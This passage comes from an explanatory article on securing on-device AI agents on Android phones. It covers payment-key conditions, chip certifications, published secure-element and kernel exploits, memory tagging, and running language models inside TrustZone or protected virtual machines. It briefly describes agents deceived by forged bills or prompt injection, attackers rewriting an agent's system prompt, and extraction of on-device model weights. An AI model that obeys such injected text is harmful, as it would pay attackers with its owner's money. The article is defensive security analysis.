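Twenty guesses would therefore be enough to guess between 4.6% and 7.6% of the four-digit PINs correctly, at least 23 times the 0.2% for random PINs. For six-digit PINs, the risk is more than 3,000 times the risk for random ones. None of the differences between four-digit and six-digit PINs was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people have many memorable four-digit numbers, such as dates, but resort to numbers like 123456 when they need six digits.

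The participants were mostly young and were choosing a PIN for a survey, so the exact figures may differ for real phones. A thief who knows the owner's birthday could do better than the simulation. A hundred guesses were enough to crack only 1.9% of longer passwords, compared with 35.5% of the patterns that some Android users draw on a grid.

### Stealing a key and using it

An attacker who controls the operating system might use any app's keys on the phone but can't extract them, according to Android Developers. If a bank app's key is in the secure element, for example, he may be able to send the chip a payment order, just as the app would, and have the chip sign it.

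Keeping the key inside the chip limits the damage an attacker can do. An attacker who copies a key can sign payments from his own computer for as long as the bank accepts the key. Without a copy, he can sign only while he controls the phone, and he loses access when the owner turns it off or removes the malware. Any payments he has already had signed still carry valid signatures.

An app can restrict this kind of misuse by creating the key with conditions that nobody can change later, such as requiring the owner's PIN, fingerprint or face. The secure hardware that checks the PIN or fingerprint issues an authenticated token, and the hardware holding the key verifies the token before signing. The operating system carries the token between them but can't forge one, even if it is compromised.

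According to the Android Open Source Project, an attacker who controls Android can change the phone's PIN and then enter the new one, but this makes the keys tied to the old PIN useless.

The app must also set how long an approval lasts. It can allow a time window, such as five minutes, during which the key works without further checks. The owner may start this window just by unlocking the phone to check the weather. Alternatively, the app can require a separate approval for each use, so that one fingerprint permits one signature.

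For the agent that pays the electricity bill, the choice makes a large difference:

| Condition on the payment key | Thief who knows the PIN | Compromised operating system | Agent deceived by a forged bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Can pay | Can pay at any time | Can pay |
| PIN or fingerprint, valid for five minutes | Can pay | Can pay during the window | Can pay during the window |
| Fingerprint for each payment | Can't pay without the owner's finger | Can misuse each approval once | Can pay if the owner approves |

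The last setting is the safest, but it prevents the agent from paying bills while its owner is asleep. It also doesn't guarantee that the owner knows what he is approving, since a compromised operating system can show a false amount. Android's Protected Confirmation feature is meant to address this problem. The Android Open Source Project's *Android security features* describes it as a way to formally confirm critical transactions such as payments.

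An app's developer should also decide whether to accept only a fingerprint or the PIN as well. A thief who has watched the owner type the PIN could add his own fingerprint to the phone. By default, adding a fingerprint permanently disables any key that accepts only biometrics, so the thief can't use the payment key, and the owner has to register with the bank again. Google has also extended its Identity Check to every app that uses Android's standard biometric prompt, including banking apps, so a PIN alone is not enough in those apps when the phone is away from trusted places.

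The agent must not be able to answer these prompts itself. Android's compatibility rules forbid PIN entry and biometric prompts on virtual devices, so an agent that fills in a payment form on a virtual display has to ask the owner to approve the payment on the real screen.

An app can restrict a key to certain algorithms or dates, or require the owner's recent approval, but it can't restrict the key to certain amounts or payees. The secure element signs a payment order without checking whether it is for €80 or €8,000. A spending limit for the agent has to come from the bank's server, which can read the order. Date limits can also fail. Secure hardware often has no clock of its own and leaves the date check to the operating system, so an attacker who controls the phone might be able to use an agent's key after it expires.

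### What AVA_VAN.5 tests

AVA_VAN.5 is the highest level of vulnerability testing in Common Criteria, a 31-country system for evaluating security products. A laboratory studies the product's design and then tries to break it. It scores each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. To pass at level 5, a chip has to withstand attackers with "high" potential. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* describes them as highly skilled, motivated and well funded.

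The better-known EAL number measures something broader, including how thoroughly the maker documented and tested the design. Samsung says its components have been evaluated at "EAL4+ or higher" on a seven-level scale. The plus sign stands for extra requirements, and PP0084 includes AVA_VAN.5 among them. Android recommends EAL5 with AVA_VAN.5 for StrongBox hardware.

A certificate for the chip doesn't cover the rest of the phone. Google's Pixel phones with Android 16 received a separate certificate in May 2026, and sec-certs' *Google Pixel Devices on Android 16* (2026) lists its vulnerability testing as AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level. At that level, the laboratory looks mainly for publicly known weaknesses and tests against an attacker with basic abilities. The agent runs on this less thoroughly tested part of the phone, even if its payment key is in a chip that passed at level 5.

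### Published attacks on secure elements

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its timing or radio emissions. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab described one against the YubiKey 5, a USB security key containing a secure element made by Infineon.

Roche opened the case, placed a probe near the chip and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it signed data. The duration of one step in the calculation varied slightly with a secret number, and with that number he could compute the private key. The equipment cost roughly $11,000. He needed the device for only a few minutes and did the rest of the computation later. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

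Infineon prepared a fix for its software library, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced the library in new devices. Owners of older YubiKeys can't update them.

A thief who tried this on a phone would have to reach the chip without damaging it and then make it sign something. If the key requires a fingerprint for each signature, the thief can't produce a signature to record. The phone's owner can, which matters for any secret that a bank or a model's developer wants to keep from the owner.

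Quarkslab's Damiano Melotti and Maxime Rossi Bellom showed in 2022 that an attacker may not need a laboratory to extract keys. They found a bug in the software of the Titan M, the predecessor of the Titan M2. A malformed request made the chip write a single byte in the wrong place in memory. They used this to run their own code on the chip and read out keys that StrongBox was protecting. To send the request, an attacker needed either control of Android or a direct connection to the wires between the main processor and the chip.

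The same researchers examined Android's file encryption at REcon (2023), a reverse engineering conference. They assumed an attacker with full physical access to a phone that is switched off. The PIN and the secure element together protect the owner's files on such a phone. An attacker who can run code inside the chip can bypass its limit on PIN guesses, and a four-digit PIN then offers very little protection. Google fixed the Titan M bug in its June 2022 update, so a stolen phone without the update remained vulnerable.

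## How the operating system is taken over, and how memory tagging resists it

A secure element protects the keys inside it, but the agent runs in ordinary memory under the kernel's control. An attacker who takes over the kernel can therefore read and control the agent without attacking the secure element. Attackers often take over the kernel by exploiting a memory error, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Memory tagging, a feature of newer processors, catches many of these errors as they happen.

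### What control of the kernel gives an attacker

The kernel keeps a map of all the phone's ordinary memory, including every app's. An attacker who takes over the kernel while the agent is paying the electricity bill can read the email and the agent's cache in decrypted form, along with any login tokens the agent holds.

An attacker in the kernel can also write his order straight into the system prompt or the owner's request, so he doesn't have to hope, as someone who sends a prompt injection does, that the model will obey text in an email. He can even replace the action the model chooses with another.

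An attacker who controls Android may not need the agent. Android receives touches from a driver in the kernel, so he can create fake taps that Android can't distinguish from real ones. He can also copy the screen image from memory. The flag that hid secure pages from Doubao won't stop him, because Android enforces it. Afterwards he can delete the log of the agent's calls to other apps.

Spyware already exploits this kind of access. SamMobile describes an attack on Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates that began with a link in a text message. The attack combined browser flaws with a graphics driver flaw to install spyware that captured data from chat and browser apps. An agent would be a convenient target for such spyware because it gathers text from many apps in one place.

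An agent in a protected virtual machine would have some defence, but an ordinary agent has none.

### Why phone makers' own code is a target

An attacker first has to run code on the phone, either by persuading the owner to install a malicious app or by exploiting a flaw in software already on it. Notebookcheck reports that malformed image files sent over WhatsApp installed spyware called Landfall on Samsung phones in 2025, without the victims clicking anything.

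From inside an app's sandbox, the attacker then needs a flaw in kernel code that he can reach. In *OEMpocalypse Now* (2026), Lukas Maar of the security company Calif sorts that code by who wrote it. Maar wanted an attack that would work reliably on as many phones as possible with little adjustment.

All Android phones share some Linux code, so one flaw there can affect a Samsung, a Pixel and a Xiaomi. Maar gives the example of IonStack, which used a single memory-management flaw to take full control of phones from several makers. But outside researchers have examined this code for years, and the remaining flaws usually give an attacker only limited control over a small piece of memory. The attacker's exploit also has to work across different kernel versions, makers' modifications and amounts of memory.

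Drivers for the phone's chips often contain more powerful flaws, because these drivers give hardware such as the graphics processor direct access to whole pages, the fixed-size blocks of memory that the kernel allocates. However, a flaw in one chip's driver may affect only some of a maker's phones. Samsung, for example, sells flagship phones with different chips in different regions.

Maar looked for flaws in the code that phone makers add to Android. A maker tends to use the same component across its range, whichever chip each phone contains. Android's access rules keep ordinary apps away from most of this code, and Maar suspects that it has received less scrutiny as a result. None of the kernel flaws he found was subtle, and he thinks a focused review of each driver would probably have caught them.

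Attackers can't use an exploit for Samsung's code on a Xiaomi phone. Some of the attacks also need two separate flaws, one to get from the app to a more privileged program and another in the kernel driver. Fixing either flaw breaks the attack until the attacker finds a replacement.

### Which phones Calif took over

Maar published his results on 31 August 2026. He built one attack for Samsung, one for Xiaomi and one for the Oppo family, which includes OnePlus and Realme. Each starts from an ordinary app that asks for no permissions and ends with root, the highest level of privilege in Android:

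| Phone | Chip | Firmware | State before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | July 2026 | Locked bootloader |
| Samsung Galaxy S26 | Exynos 2600 | July 2026 | Locked bootloader |
| Xiaomi 17 | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | July 2026 | Locked bootloader |
| Oppo Find X9 Ultra | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | July 2026 | Locked bootloader |
| OnePlus Ace 6 Ultra | MediaTek Dimensity 9500 | July 2026 | Locked bootloader |
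| Samsung Galaxy S23 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | March 2025 | Already rooted, for development |

The five locked phones had the latest firmware available in early August. Maar infers that the Samsung attack covers all the company's flagships, at least from the Galaxy S23 to the S26 series and the recent folding Z models. He makes similar claims for most of Xiaomi's mid-range and flagship phones and for recent Oppo, OnePlus and Realme flagships, though he lists no Realme phone among those he tested. The inference is reasonable where phones share the vulnerable component, but cheaper Samsung phones may lack it. The method doesn't apply to Google's Pixels because they don't run these makers' code, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Root из ничего*.

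After each takeover, the phone still reported a locked bootloader and a "green" result from verified boot, which checks the software only at start-up.

Samsung's September 2026 security release may block the attack on its phones. On Android 14 to 17, it fixes two flaws that Maar found in DualDAR, a Samsung component that adds a second layer of encryption to work data. Samsung Mobile's *CVE-2026-21102* (2026) describes one as a use-after-free, the type of error Maar exploits, in which software keeps using memory after releasing it. Samsung Mobile's *CVE-2026-21101* (2026) describes the other as a failure to check input properly.

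Both flaws require an attacker who already has some privileges, so they would fit the second stage of Maar's Samsung attack. But Antipov noted in mid-September that Maar hadn't yet explained how they relate to it. Maar doesn't mention fixes from Xiaomi or the Oppo family. He is saving the technical details of all three attacks for later articles.

Attackers were already using the same type of error in a Samsung driver before a fix existed, according to *CVE-2024-44068*, an analysis by Google's security research team, Project Zero.

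### Samsung's extra kernel protections

Samsung adds defences that limit what an attacker can do with a kernel flaw. Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP) uses a hypervisor to prevent changes to the kernel's code and important memory tables. A related feature, KDP, protects data such as the record of each program's privileges.

Pazukhin (2026), in *From graphics driver to root shell*, considers an attacker who can use a driver flaw to read and write any physical memory. On a standard Linux kernel, he could give his program root privileges by changing its record. On a Galaxy phone, the simple methods of running his own code crash the kernel and restart the phone. Pazukhin describes four layers of protection and ways that real attackers have got past them.

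These layers make it harder for an attacker to gain root access, but they do little to protect the agent's privacy. An attacker who can already read any part of physical memory can find the agent's conversation there without changing anything that RKP guards.

Protective code can also have flaws. *Samsung KNOX Kernel UAF Exposes Millions of Galaxy Devices* (Paganini, 2026) reports a use-after-free bug in two Samsung kernel components that help check whether programs are genuine. Samsung fixed it in January 2026.

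### How memory tagging works

Memory errors once made up around 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, according to Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026). Google has reduced that share by writing new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these errors. Much of a phone's software is still written in older languages, and memory tagging is a way to protect that software without rewriting it.

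Arm's version is called the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). Arm's *Enable Memory Tagging Extension on Google Pixel 8* compares it to a lock and key:

1. A program asks for memory. The allocator, the software that hands memory out, picks a tag from 0 to 15.
2. The allocator puts this tag on each 16-byte block of the memory. It puts the same tag in the pointer, the address that the program will use to reach it.
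3. Whenever the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags.
4. If they differ, the processor blocks the access and the operating system can stop the program.

Suppose a mail app stores a message in memory with tag 5, next to memory with tag 9. An attacker sends a message that is too long, and a bug in the app makes it try to write the excess into the neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The app's pointer still carries tag 5, which doesn't match tag 9, so the processor stops the write.

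Tagging can also catch a use-after-free. When the program frees the memory, the allocator can change its tag from 5 to 12 before reusing it. An old pointer with tag 5 then no longer works.

The tags take up 4 bits for every 128 bits of memory, or about 3%. On a phone with 12 GB, that comes to 384 MB. Checking them also slows the phone somewhat.

### The chance that a bad access passes

A four-bit tag has 2^4 = 16 possible values. If the allocator chooses tags at random, the memory that a bad pointer reaches is equally likely to have any of them, and only one matches the pointer:

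```
one bad access passes:                1/16 = 6.25%
two independent accesses both pass:   (1/16)^2 = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%
at least one of 11 attempts passes:   1 − (15/16)^11 ≈ 51%
```

An attacker who can keep trying will therefore eventually succeed. But each failed attempt stops the program, and a failed attempt on the kernel can restart the phone, which the owner may notice. The attacker has a better chance against a background service that restarts quietly.

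An allocator can always give neighbouring pieces of memory different tags, so that the processor catches every overflow from one piece into the next. The 1 in 16 chance of a missed error applies when a bad pointer lands on memory whose tag is unrelated to the pointer's.

It also applies only while the tags stay secret. An attacker who learns them can wait for memory with a matching tag, or forge a pointer with the right tag, and the access will then pass the check every time. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* cites two research projects, StickyTags and TikTag, that revealed tags on Google's Pixels. They exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it will need them. Discarded instructions still cause small differences in timing, which let an attacker test guesses at a tag without crashing anything. These attacks bypassed tagging in Chrome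 and in the Linux kernel.

Under Arm's original design, the processor doesn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, which can hold important settings. Tagging also misses an overflow that stays inside a single piece of memory, because the whole piece has the same tag.

When memory tagging runs in synchronous mode, the processor stops a bad access before it takes effect, but in asynchronous mode it reports the mismatch later, and the attacker can do damage in the meantime.

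Tagging might not have stopped Maar's attacks, which exploit leftover access to a page that the kernel has already reused. In some drivers, that access belongs to a device such as the graphics chip. MTE checks only the main processor's accesses, so a device can reach the page without a tag check.

Tagging also does not catch logic errors. The Hacker News' *Unpatched OnePlus Flaws Let Installed Android Apps Gain Root Without Permissions* (2026) describes two flaws that researcher Rasmus Moorats found in OnePlus's own software. One privileged service accepted requests from any app without checking which app was calling. Every memory access involved could be valid, so tagging had nothing to detect. Moorats confirmed the attack on a OnePlus 15 and a OnePlus 12 Pro, and the company told him that other OnePlus and Oppo phones were affected. OnePlus warned him that he could face legal action, but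 he published on 24 September 2026, before the company had released a fix.

### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It is always on, and it protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes. It combines three defences:

- **Allocators that sort memory by type.** They keep different kinds of data on separate pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace one kind with another. On their own, they can't separate small items of the same kind within a page.
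- **Enhanced tagging.** Apple uses tags for those smaller items and always checks them synchronously. It worked with Arm on a stricter standard, under which code that strays from tagged into untagged memory must still present the right tag.
- **Protection for the tags.** Apple designed its chips so that tag values can't influence speculative execution. The system also frequently reseeds the generator that picks tags, which makes them harder to predict.

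Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. It tried to adapt earlier spyware attacks to the new system but couldn't rebuild any of them, even after substituting new flaws for the blocked ones. Apple chose the attacks and ran the tests itself, so the result is better evidence about known methods than about future ones. Apple acknowledges that some errors can survive, including overflows within a single piece of memory, but says they are extremely rare.

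An agent from another company benefits from the protected kernel, but tagging covers the agent's own memory only if its developer opts in.

### Android and the Pixel 11

The Pixel 8 was the first phone on sale with usable memory tagging, as Brand (2023) of Google Project Zero reported, but Google has never turned it on by default. Owners of supported Pixels can enable it through a developer setting, but Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* doesn't recommend this for normal use because it may make the phone slower or less stable. Android 16's Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting for people at higher risk, uses tagging for a few processes.

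GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, uses tagging in the kernel and almost all of its own system processes. It also lets owners turn tagging on for any app they install, so they can protect an agent even if its developer hasn't opted in.

In late August 2026, GrapheneOS's developers announced that they couldn't finish the Pixel 11 version of their operating system because the phone lacked memory tagging. They suspected Google had removed the hardware to save money. A few days later, they found that the chip supported tagging but the phone's firmware had disabled it.

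Privacy Guides reported that Google didn't answer their questions. One Pixel owner did get a reply from Google's customer support and posted the exchange on the GrapheneOS forum as *Google Support confirms hardware MTE in Tensor G6*. The support agent first suggested a developer setting that wasn't on the phone. When asked again, the agent confirmed that the hardware was present but "currently not active in the public version of the software", and couldn't say when that would change. *Conditions for GrapheneOS support on the Pixel 11* (2026) found no public explanation from Google by mid-November.

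Google's December 2026 update enabled memory tagging on the Pixel 11 (Keverenge, 2026, *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*). GrapheneOS had already tested a preview and found the speed "more than good enough" (Simons, 2026, *GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 is almost here*). But Google's own version of Android still uses tagging only in Advanced Protection Mode, so an agent on a Pixel 11 with default settings runs without tagging.

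## TrustZone: running the language model in the secure world

Memory tagging makes the kernel harder to take over, but it doesn't help once an attacker has succeeded. Even a compromised kernel can't access the part of the phone's memory reserved for TrustZone's secure world, and researchers have recently run whole language models there.

### How TrustZone divides a phone

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, explain how the hardware separates the normal world, where Android runs, from the secure world:

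- **Processor.** Each core runs in either a secure or a non-secure state. When Android needs something from the secure world, its kernel executes a special instruction that passes control to the secure monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the processor. The monitor then switches the state.
- **Memory.** A controller can mark eight regions of physical memory as secure, and it blocks any access to them from the non-secure state. Each region has to be one unbroken block.
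- **Devices.** A second controller assigns each device, such as a fingerprint sensor, to one of the worlds. Android can't send commands to a secure device, and only secure devices can read secure memory directly.

Programs in the secure world are called trusted apps. Their usual jobs, such as matching fingerprints and playing copy-protected films, need little memory and no special processor, so makers have the phone reserve a small amount of secure memory at startup and leave the rest to Android.

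The secure world can read Android's memory, but Android can't read the secure world's. A serious flaw in the secure world can therefore be worse than one in Android's kernel.

### How people steal models from phones

A developer who puts a model in an app gives a copy to everyone who installs it. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study in which 41% of apps that used machine learning left their models unprotected. The researchers could still extract 66% of the models that developers had protected or encrypted. In a larger study, cited in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

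Encrypting the file isn't enough because the app has to decrypt the model to use it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tools that copy the model from memory once the app has decrypted it. One of them, DeMistify, automates the process and could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Other attacks infer a model's structure from the phone's power consumption or processor cache use.

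If the app decrypts and runs the model in the secure world, the readable copy is never in memory that Android can reach.

### Why a language model fits badly

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 8 GB. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB just after starting up. It also reports that the throughput of a PostgreSQL database in the normal world fell 43%, from 1,545.51 to 882.81 transactions per second, when the secure world permanently reserved 8 GB for a model.

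The alternative is to reserve the memory only when the owner asks the model something. But a secure region must be one continuous block, and Android's data is scattered throughout memory, so the kernel first has to move that data out of the way. On Wu and colleagues' test board, allocating 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

Wang and colleagues measured the whole start-up cost of a simple design, using Llama-3-8B. The reading time below is what remains after subtracting their other figures from the total:

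| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the software that runs the model | 2.3 s |
| Clear and reserve the memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | about 4.2 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
| Total | 11.6 s |

The model then has to process the prompt, which took 164 seconds on the main processor for 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The neural processor, which is built for this kind of arithmetic, was 12.5 times as fast. But makers assign it to the normal world, where apps use it for jobs such as retouching photos. Its driver and the Linux code the driver depends on total more than 60,000 lines, which would be a large addition to the secure world's trusted computing base. Switching the neural processor between two full drivers also takes 32 milliseconds each time.

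### Hiding only part of the model

Some designs avoid these problems by keeping only the light calculations in the secure world. They send the heavy ones, which multiply the input X by the weights W, to a graphics processor in the normal world. The secure world first disguises the weights, for example with a secret matrix T that shuffles and rescales their columns:

```
the secure world releases:         W' = W T
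the graphics processor computes:   X W'
the secure world recovers:         (X W') T⁻¹ = X W
```

Undoing the disguise has to take much less computation than the original multiplication, or handing the work over would be pointless, and this requirement rules out the strongest disguises.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several leading schemes share a weakness. They shuffle and rescale the columns of the model's weights, but if each column is pictured as an arrow, neither step changes the direction it points. Developers often build a private model by training a public one further, which leaves the arrows pointing in nearly the same directions. The phone's owner can therefore match the private model's columns to the public model's and rebuild most of the private model. The owner then trains this copy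 on a small amount of data, typically less than 1% of the original training set, until it performs about as well as the original.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another attack on ArrowCloak, one of these schemes. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise, but they tested it only against their existing attack, not against one adapted to defeat it. Keeping the whole model in the secure world removes the need for a disguise.

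### TZ-LLM: loading the model while it runs

TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues' system, does keep the whole model inside. It takes advantage of the fact that a language model uses its weights in a fixed order, one layer after another, so it can start work before all 8 GB have arrived:

1. Android's kernel frees a stretch of memory next to the part already in use and reads the next encrypted weights into it.
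2. The secure world checks that the new memory adjoins the old, extends the secure region to cover it and decrypts the weights. Android can't get the decryption key.
3. While the model computes with one layer, the system prepares the next.
4. After the answer, the system releases memory from the end of the region, starting with the last layer, so that the region stays unbroken. If Android doesn't need all the memory back, the first layers stay loaded for the next request.

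The method is less efficient for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because the system loads all of them anyway. Apple's larger on-device model similarly uses only some of its parameters at a time.

Wang and colleagues also split the neural processor's driver. The full driver stays in Android, where it manages power and the queue of jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the secure world and only launches the model's jobs. For each job, it puts an empty placeholder in Android's queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, Android hands the neural processor over to the secure driver.

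The secure driver then blocks Android from the neural processor's controls and waits for any running Android job to finish before giving the neural processor access to secure memory. If it gave access earlier, a malicious Android job that was still running could copy the weights out. The secure driver also numbers its jobs, so a compromised operating system can't repeat them or change their order.

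The team tested the system on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. They ran TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B on three sets of prompts, one of which involved operating phone apps:

| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| Simple secure design on the main processor | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
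| Unprotected model in the normal world, loaded from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |

In the first comparison, answers began roughly 4 to 11 times sooner. Much of that gain comes from using the neural processor, which cut the wait by up to 87.2% in one set of tests. The second comparison better shows how much delay protection adds. TZ-LLM does worse against an unprotected model already in memory, especially on short chat prompts, where loading the weights accounts for most of the wait.

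### FlexServe: memory that Android can reclaim

TZ-LLM hides much of the delay in clearing memory, but Wu and colleagues wanted to remove that delay. They also saw a problem in how the two worlds share memory, because neither operating system has information about the other's needs. If the secure world keeps the model loaded, other apps slow down, as the database did. If it releases the memory after every answer, the next request takes much longer to start.

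The FlexServe system lets Android manage the model's memory without being able to read it. A small hypervisor controls a second map of memory, which Android's kernel can't change. To protect a page, the hypervisor removes it from Android's map and from the maps that devices use. The protected pages can be anywhere in memory, so Android doesn't have to clear an unbroken block. Allocating 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44.

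When Android runs short of memory, it can request pages back from FlexServe. FlexServe releases model weights first because it can erase them and reload them later. It has to encrypt and save cached conversations before releasing their pages.

Wang and colleagues rejected a second memory map for TZ-LLM because it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8%. FlexServe uses one but switches it off when the model has been idle for a while. While it is off, a compromised kernel could tamper with the hypervisor, so the secure monitor stores a hash of the hypervisor and checks it before switching protection back on. This takes about 3 milliseconds.

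Wu and colleagues tested FlexServe on a NanoPC-T6, another development board with 16 GB of memory. On average, the first token arrived 10.05 times as fast as in a simple TrustZone design and 2.44 times as fast as in an improved version that used the neural processor and loaded weights while computing. That version works much like TZ-LLM, but the team didn't test TZ-LLM itself. In ten agent tasks, some of which used several models, FlexServe was on average 14.15 times as fast as the simple design and 2.94 times as fast as the improved one. Ordinary apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance, but in this test they took turns with the model rather than running at the same time.

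Both systems are still prototypes on development boards. Wu and colleagues had to rely on a community project that had reverse-engineered the neural processor, because the chip maker's software didn't allow the changes they needed. An independent developer would also need the phone maker to sign each trusted app. Huang and colleagues found that phones still lack a widely adopted way for developers to run models in a TEE.

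### What the owner gains

Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM mainly to protect the developer's weights from a "curious user" or a malicious app that has taken over the operating system. They exclude physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone doesn't encrypt, even though a phone's owner could attempt them.

They also exclude side-channel attacks. Android can measure how much memory each block of weights needs and how long each job on the neural processor takes. An attacker may be able to infer the model's structure from these measurements, but not its weights. The team knew of no public case of someone stealing a phone's language model through a side channel.

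The owner may benefit indirectly. A developer who trusts the protection may be willing to put a good model on the phone, and then the owner's messages don't have to go to the cloud. The direct benefit is smaller. The model's key-value cache stays hidden from a compromised operating system, but the original messages don't:

| What a compromised operating system can reach | Only the model in the secure world | The agent's runtime there too |
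|---|---|---|
| Model weights and cache | No | No |
| The agent's requests and the model's answers | Yes | No |
| The email in the mail app | Yes | Yes |
| The payment form in the bank's app | Yes | Yes |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that FlexServe can't protect requests sent by an ordinary Android app. When the agent pays the electricity bill, an attacker in the kernel can change the account number in the email before the model reads it, or in the model's answer. FlexServe signs each answer together with a hash of the request, so a remote server could detect a changed answer. But if the attacker changes the request, FlexServe produces a valid signature for the answer to the changed request.

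Moving the runtime into the secure world would protect more, but it would also put a large program that reads text from strangers in the same environment as the phone's cryptographic keys. Newer designs isolate the agent in a virtual machine instead.

### Flaws in secure-world software

Samsung's key storage shows how a small design error can defeat the hardware. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022), in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, examined the trusted app that manages keys on Galaxy phones. It encrypts each key and gives the result to Android to store. The encryption combines the key with a stream of bits, using an operation called XOR that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The stream must never repeat, but on the Galaxy S9 an attacker who controlled Android could make the trusted app use the same one twice. He could then import a key he already knew and use it to work out a secret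 one:

```
repeated stream:                          0110
secret key 1010, encrypted:               1100
known key 0011, encrypted:                0101
1100 XOR 0101 XOR 0011 (the known key):   1010 = the secret key
```

The Galaxy S10, S20 and S21 added a random value that prevented this, but their software still supported an older format without it. An attacker who had taken over Android could make the phone store new keys in the old format and then extract them. Keys created before the takeover remained safe. Shakevsky and colleagues estimated that the flaws affected about 100 million phones.

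An attacker can use a copied key without a fingerprint, even if the key requires one, and the phone's attestation still certifies that the key is in secure hardware. The team demonstrated this by logging in to a test server that used keys instead of passwords. Samsung fixed the S9 flaw in August 2021 by no longer letting Android choose the value that caused the repetition. In October 2021 it removed the old format from the newer phones.

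Trusted apps need rollback counters too. Android stores these apps among its ordinary files, so an attacker who controls Android can replace a fixed version with an old, flawed one whose signature is still valid. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer (2024) collected 35,541 copies of trusted apps from 1,330 firmware releases for 51 phone models. They found 265 cases, across 29 of the models, in which a phone with its latest firmware would still accept a version with a publicly known flaw. A Xiaomi Redmi 9A even loaded a flawed app that Xiaomi had never shipped on that phone.

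Of the five phone makers in the study, only Samsung used rollback counters. Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it protects phones released after the Galaxy S22 but can't apply the fix to the older phones they had reported. Google, which the study didn't cover, avoids the problem on the Pixel 6 and later by loading only the trusted apps included in the signed firmware.

*Not To Be Trusted*, presented in December 2025, describes an attack on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S that begins with control of Android. The researchers loaded an old trusted app that treated numbers from Android as memory addresses, and used this flaw to run their own code in the secure world. A badly configured memory service then let them read and write all the phone's physical memory. They changed the PIN check to accept any PIN and extracted keys for copy-protected video. MediaTek, which supplied the app, had already fixed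 the flaw, and the standards body GlobalPlatform had made the missing check explicit in its rules, but the phone still loaded the old version. An attacker with this much control could also copy a language model and its cache from the secure world.

Those attacks all require control of Android first, but a thief may not need it. In March 2026, Android Authority reported that a team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, had connected a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and broken the phone's protection within 45 seconds. The attack recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets before Android had started. Ledger linked the flaw to MediaTek chips that use Trustonic's secure-world software. Trustonic told Android Authority that the same version of its software didn't have the problem on other makers' chips.

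## Protected virtual machines and exclaves for the agent's data

A protected virtual machine hides an agent's memory from the phone's main operating system without putting the agent beside the phone's keys in TrustZone's secure world. An agent running in Android has no defence against an attacker who takes full control of the phone, as Maar did on current Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo phones, starting from an ordinary app. In October 2026 Google announced a system that keeps the personal data behind AI assistants in a protected virtual machine. Apple has a different design, Secure Exclaves, for sound and video from its devices' sensors.

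### How pKVM hides a page of memory

Arm processors have four levels of privilege. Apps run at the lowest, and the kernel runs one level up. Google's hypervisor, pKVM, has more privileges than the kernel, and the secure monitor that switches to TrustZone has the most.

To find the physical address when a program reads or writes memory, the processor translates the program's address with a table that the kernel controls. It can then apply a second table, which only the hypervisor can change. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* explains that KVM, the Linux hypervisor on which Google built pKVM, applies the second table only to virtual machines, so the main kernel can read all of their memory. pKVM applies the second table to Android as well.

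Suppose Android starts a virtual machine for an agent:

1. Android's kernel donates pages 2 and 3 of physical memory.
2. The hypervisor records the virtual machine as the owner and removes both pages from Android's second table.
3. The agent stores an email in page 2.
4. The virtual machine asks the hypervisor to share page 3 with Android, so that the two can exchange messages there.
5. When the virtual machine stops, the hypervisor wipes the pages and gives them back to Android.

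If an attacker takes over Android's kernel after step 3, he can rewrite Android's own table to point at page 2, but the processor still consults the hypervisor's table:

```
agent:            address → virtual machine's table → hypervisor's table → page 2
hostile kernel:   address → Android's table         → hypervisor's table → blocked
```

The blocked attempt causes an error that can crash the program responsible or the whole kernel.

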